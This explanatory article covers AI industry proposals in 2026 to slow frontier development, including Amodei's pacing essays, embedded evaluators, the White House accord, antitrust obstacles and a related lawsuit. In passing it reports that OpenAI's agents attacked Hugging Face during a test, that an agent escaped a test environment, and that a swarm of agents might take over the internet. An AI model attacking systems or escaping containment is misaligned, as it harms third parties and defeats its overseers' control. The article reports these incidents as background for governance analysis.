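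The authority is modeled on FINRA, but FINRA has far more power because federal law requires most brokers to join it and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary AI body could do little to a company that failed a test except expel it. Meta and Nvidia already oppose the plan, so at least one frontier developer might never join.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, Constantin reports. They asked the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The letter did not commit their employers to anything, but AI companies compete hard for researchers, so it is harder for them to ignore than a letter from outsiders.

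The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says he wrote his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because of this attack and because AI had started to speed up AI research (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

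Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so safety researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with evaluators to confirm that they have done so, while training continues. His plan has three steps:

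1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

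Anthropic committed only to the first step of Amodei's three-step plan. Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Hassabis also expressed support. Elon Musk backed Amodei but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

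Musk's version is a different policy, because a company that delayed releases but trained at full speed could still use its best models internally to build their successors, which worries Amodei most. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, accurately describes the rivals as endorsing "variations" of the proposal. They agreed that someone should slow down, and two of them adopted the same method of outside monitoring.

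Embedded evaluators spread because one company copied another, without any joint agreement. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he encourages it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This probably works best for measures that are a small burden compared with losing a good researcher, whereas a long delay in training is a far larger one.

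Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but thinks that neither company has given them the access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. Even with limited access, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

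### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei says the accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

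Meta and Nvidia, the two companies that oppose the Standards Authority, joined the accord. They may have found the accord easier to accept because it requires less. An auditor can report that a company ignored its own rules, but none of the accord's terms would make a company train more slowly.

### Pauses by single companies

OpenAI paused twice after its own failures. Following the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI also slowed other development and suspended work on its next model, Astra. The other pause, in September, followed an agent's escape from a test environment. Both pauses were responses to specific faults, so they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI would slow down when nothing had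 gone wrong.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence on that point. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment first. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time.

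At the recent rate of progress, scores on Epoch's index rise about 1.6 points in six weeks, twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in September. If the new model is delayed by six weeks, Anthropic could lose first place. But the company has also been speeding up. If METR's estimate applied to a whole new model, an advance that once took six months would now take three, or four and a half with the delay. Anthropic would still be moving faster than a year ago, and the delay would gain far less time than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

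Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. It also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. That makes the announcement less new but more credible, since a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy them that day, which may explain some of the rise, but investors didn't seem to regard a six-week delay as a serious loss.

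### Two proposals on one day

In his second essay, Amodei mainly proposes federal law, arguing that only law can make every company comply. The table separates what he wants Congress to require from what Anthropic has already done voluntarily.

| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic's own step |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Before each new training run and before internal use, with public reports of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
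| **Testing and audits** | A government agency or licensed testers examine models, and a regulator can block release | Tests its models before release, as other major developers do |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Required inside frontier companies | Began working with them this autumn |
| **Limit on self-improvement** | A wait of about 60–90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve later ones | A wait of 14 days |
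| **Pacing** | No training or deployment beyond set capability thresholds without matching safety measures | Delayed one pretraining run |

In the last two rows, the ones that would slow development, Anthropic's own steps are much weaker than the proposed law. The waiting period would interrupt the cycle in which each model helps build the next, while exempting some safety work. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. He leaves the capability thresholds to a regulator, but an earlier Anthropic draft, sent to legislators in October, would let the Commerce Department intervene when a model could cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure 50 people.

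Hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed their own limits on how far AI may surpass people. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They proposed no law or government role, so the two most advanced companies published different schemes on the same day.

OpenAI's measure, perplexity, would also need more work before companies could share it. It is based on a model's average error in predicting each small piece of a text, and companies divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 on the logarithmic scale that researchers use. If one model divides the passage into 500 pieces, its perplexity is e² (1,000/500 = 2), or about 7.4. If the other divides it into 400, its perplexity is e^2.5, or about 12.2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories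 calculate the score differently. They could solve this part of the problem by measuring prediction error per character on the same text, which would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal in themselves. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. Holland & Knight explain that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the pact had no other purpose, a safety justification would probably not make it legal.

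The Supreme Court rejected a similar justification in 1978. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could point to a more dramatic danger, but their argument would have the same form.

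Legal risk also depends on how an agreement is worded. The law firm Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow down together with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it doesn't require any company to slow down.

American law is somewhat more lenient toward joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, if companies register a joint project, it is not automatically illegal, and they face only ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they lose in court. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the project. A common project might therefore get legal protection more easily for its pooled work than for a promise that its members would stop competing elsewhere. OpenAI's charter promise would face the same difficulty if OpenAI carried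 it out by agreement with a rival. A full merger of the leading laboratories would face a separate review of its effect on competition.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs believe this may have harmed paying subscribers. In the class action, Buist v. Anthropic, the four want to represent other customers too and are asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

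*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. Amodei wrote that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly took a legal risk, but do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

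No judge had ruled on any of this when Stan wrote, two days after the filing. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Executives who publicly approve of the same idea may not have promised one another anything, and Musk's reply shows that they meant different things. The weeks of talks are stronger evidence, but they may have concerned the Standards Authority, which the same three companies are planning. The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers were harmed, but Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay.

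The companies' simplest defence is that they never agreed to slow down. If they win on that ground, the case will support the claim that public enthusiasm for pacing led to no joint restraint. Evidence of an agreement would help the plaintiffs, and it would also encourage anyone who hopes that rivals can restrain themselves together.

### How the government could clear the way

Congress could pass the narrow waiver that Amodei wants, which could protect companies from private lawsuits as well as from the government. The Justice Department can also review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge the plan. This would be quicker but would not stop consumers from suing. Congress or a regulator could instead impose the same limit on every company. Companies would then not need an agreement with one another, and antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby for legislation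 together.

Amodei's second essay takes this third route. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his earlier argument, from September, that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel with legislation, because passing laws takes time. The antitrust risk makes setting those standards slower than it looks.

Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies suspect that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Congress could address much of this suspicion by restricting the waiver to named safety limits, requiring a government official at every meeting, making the companies publish what they agreed, and ending the waiver after a year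 or two. If a company refused those conditions, critics would have good reason to doubt its motives.

### Whether the leaders want rules that suit them

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports the charge but thinks Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. Even so, a rule can protect the company that proposed it without the company intending it to.

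According to Il Foglio, a company that adopts a costly safeguard alone is at a disadvantage, but it may gain an advantage from having prepared first if the state then forces everyone to adopt the safeguard. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that strict rules would burden new companies most, and that evaluators may not be independent. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with that much to lose has a reason to be lenient. A public body could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators and collecting their fees from the companies.

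The details of Amodei's proposal partly count against the charge. He would let states pass stricter laws, and he opposes shielding companies from liability if they comply with the federal rules. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. But a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal law would override state law. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who thinks real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is watching this debate.

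The thresholds would mostly determine whether the rules protect the leading companies. Two independent assessments a year would hardly matter to a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on compute, but could be a serious expense for a new laboratory. If the rules applied only to models near the record, few new laboratories would have to follow them.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down. According to 虎嗅网, he worries that heavy regulation would protect the leaders, which is also Meta's objection to the Standards Authority. Meta was about half a year behind the leaders in September. It could catch up under a ceiling on capability, because the leaders would have to stop first, but an equal waiting period for everyone would probably leave it about as far behind as it was. Meta's reaction to a ceiling would help to show whether it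 objects to slowing down or to being stuck behind its rivals.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but doesn't want the company that is winning it to decide the pace. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's second essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, and that he and Senator Sanders have put the ban into a bill.

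### The missing Chinese developers

Four of the ten developers closest to the frontier in September were Chinese, and none of them takes part in any of these efforts. Amodei's second step deliberately excludes them. His third would try to include their government, but he also wants tighter controls on the chips Chinese developers can buy. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that his proposals conflict because they ask the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's leaders dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook".

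American developers could still slow down for some time even if Chinese developers did not. Epoch AI has measured an average American lead of seven months. If American developers halved their speed while Chinese developers kept theirs, a lead of that length would last 14 months. It might last longer, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would have fewer advances to copy. That would allow several months of extra safety work, but American companies would have to slow down together and have a plan for when the lead ran out.

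Bringing in Chinese companies later would require checks that both sides could trust. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance. Checks on AI training would need on-site inspections, and neither government has agreed to admit the other's inspectors.

### What joint restraint would require

Companies would be jointly restraining themselves if they met three conditions. First, they would all accept the same terms, including how to measure a model and when the limit applies. Second, someone they had no power to dismiss would check whether they kept to those terms and publish the result. Third, each company would give up something it would otherwise have done.

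| Step | Same terms? | Outside check? | Cost to each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, for sharing information | No | Small |
| Standards Authority | Still under discussion | Founders disagree about who tests | Unknown |
| Embedded evaluators | Similar promises by two companies | Yes, with incomplete access | Some loss of secrecy |
| White House accord | Yes | An auditor, with no enforcement | Small |
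| OpenAI's pauses | One company | None announced | High, by its own account |
| Anthropic's delay | One company | No published check of the dates | At least six weeks |

The companies have shared terms only for steps that demanded little of them, and each more demanding step involved just one company. They could close part of this gap with a small experiment based on Anthropic's 14-day wait. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would each agree not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research until the same number of days had passed. Because of the antitrust problem, the government would have to order the wait or clear it first. Embedded evaluators could then check internal records of which models the researchers had used, and report any breach publicly. The evaluators would also have to decide what counts as safety work, because a company that decided for itself could relabel most of its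 research as safety work and continue it.
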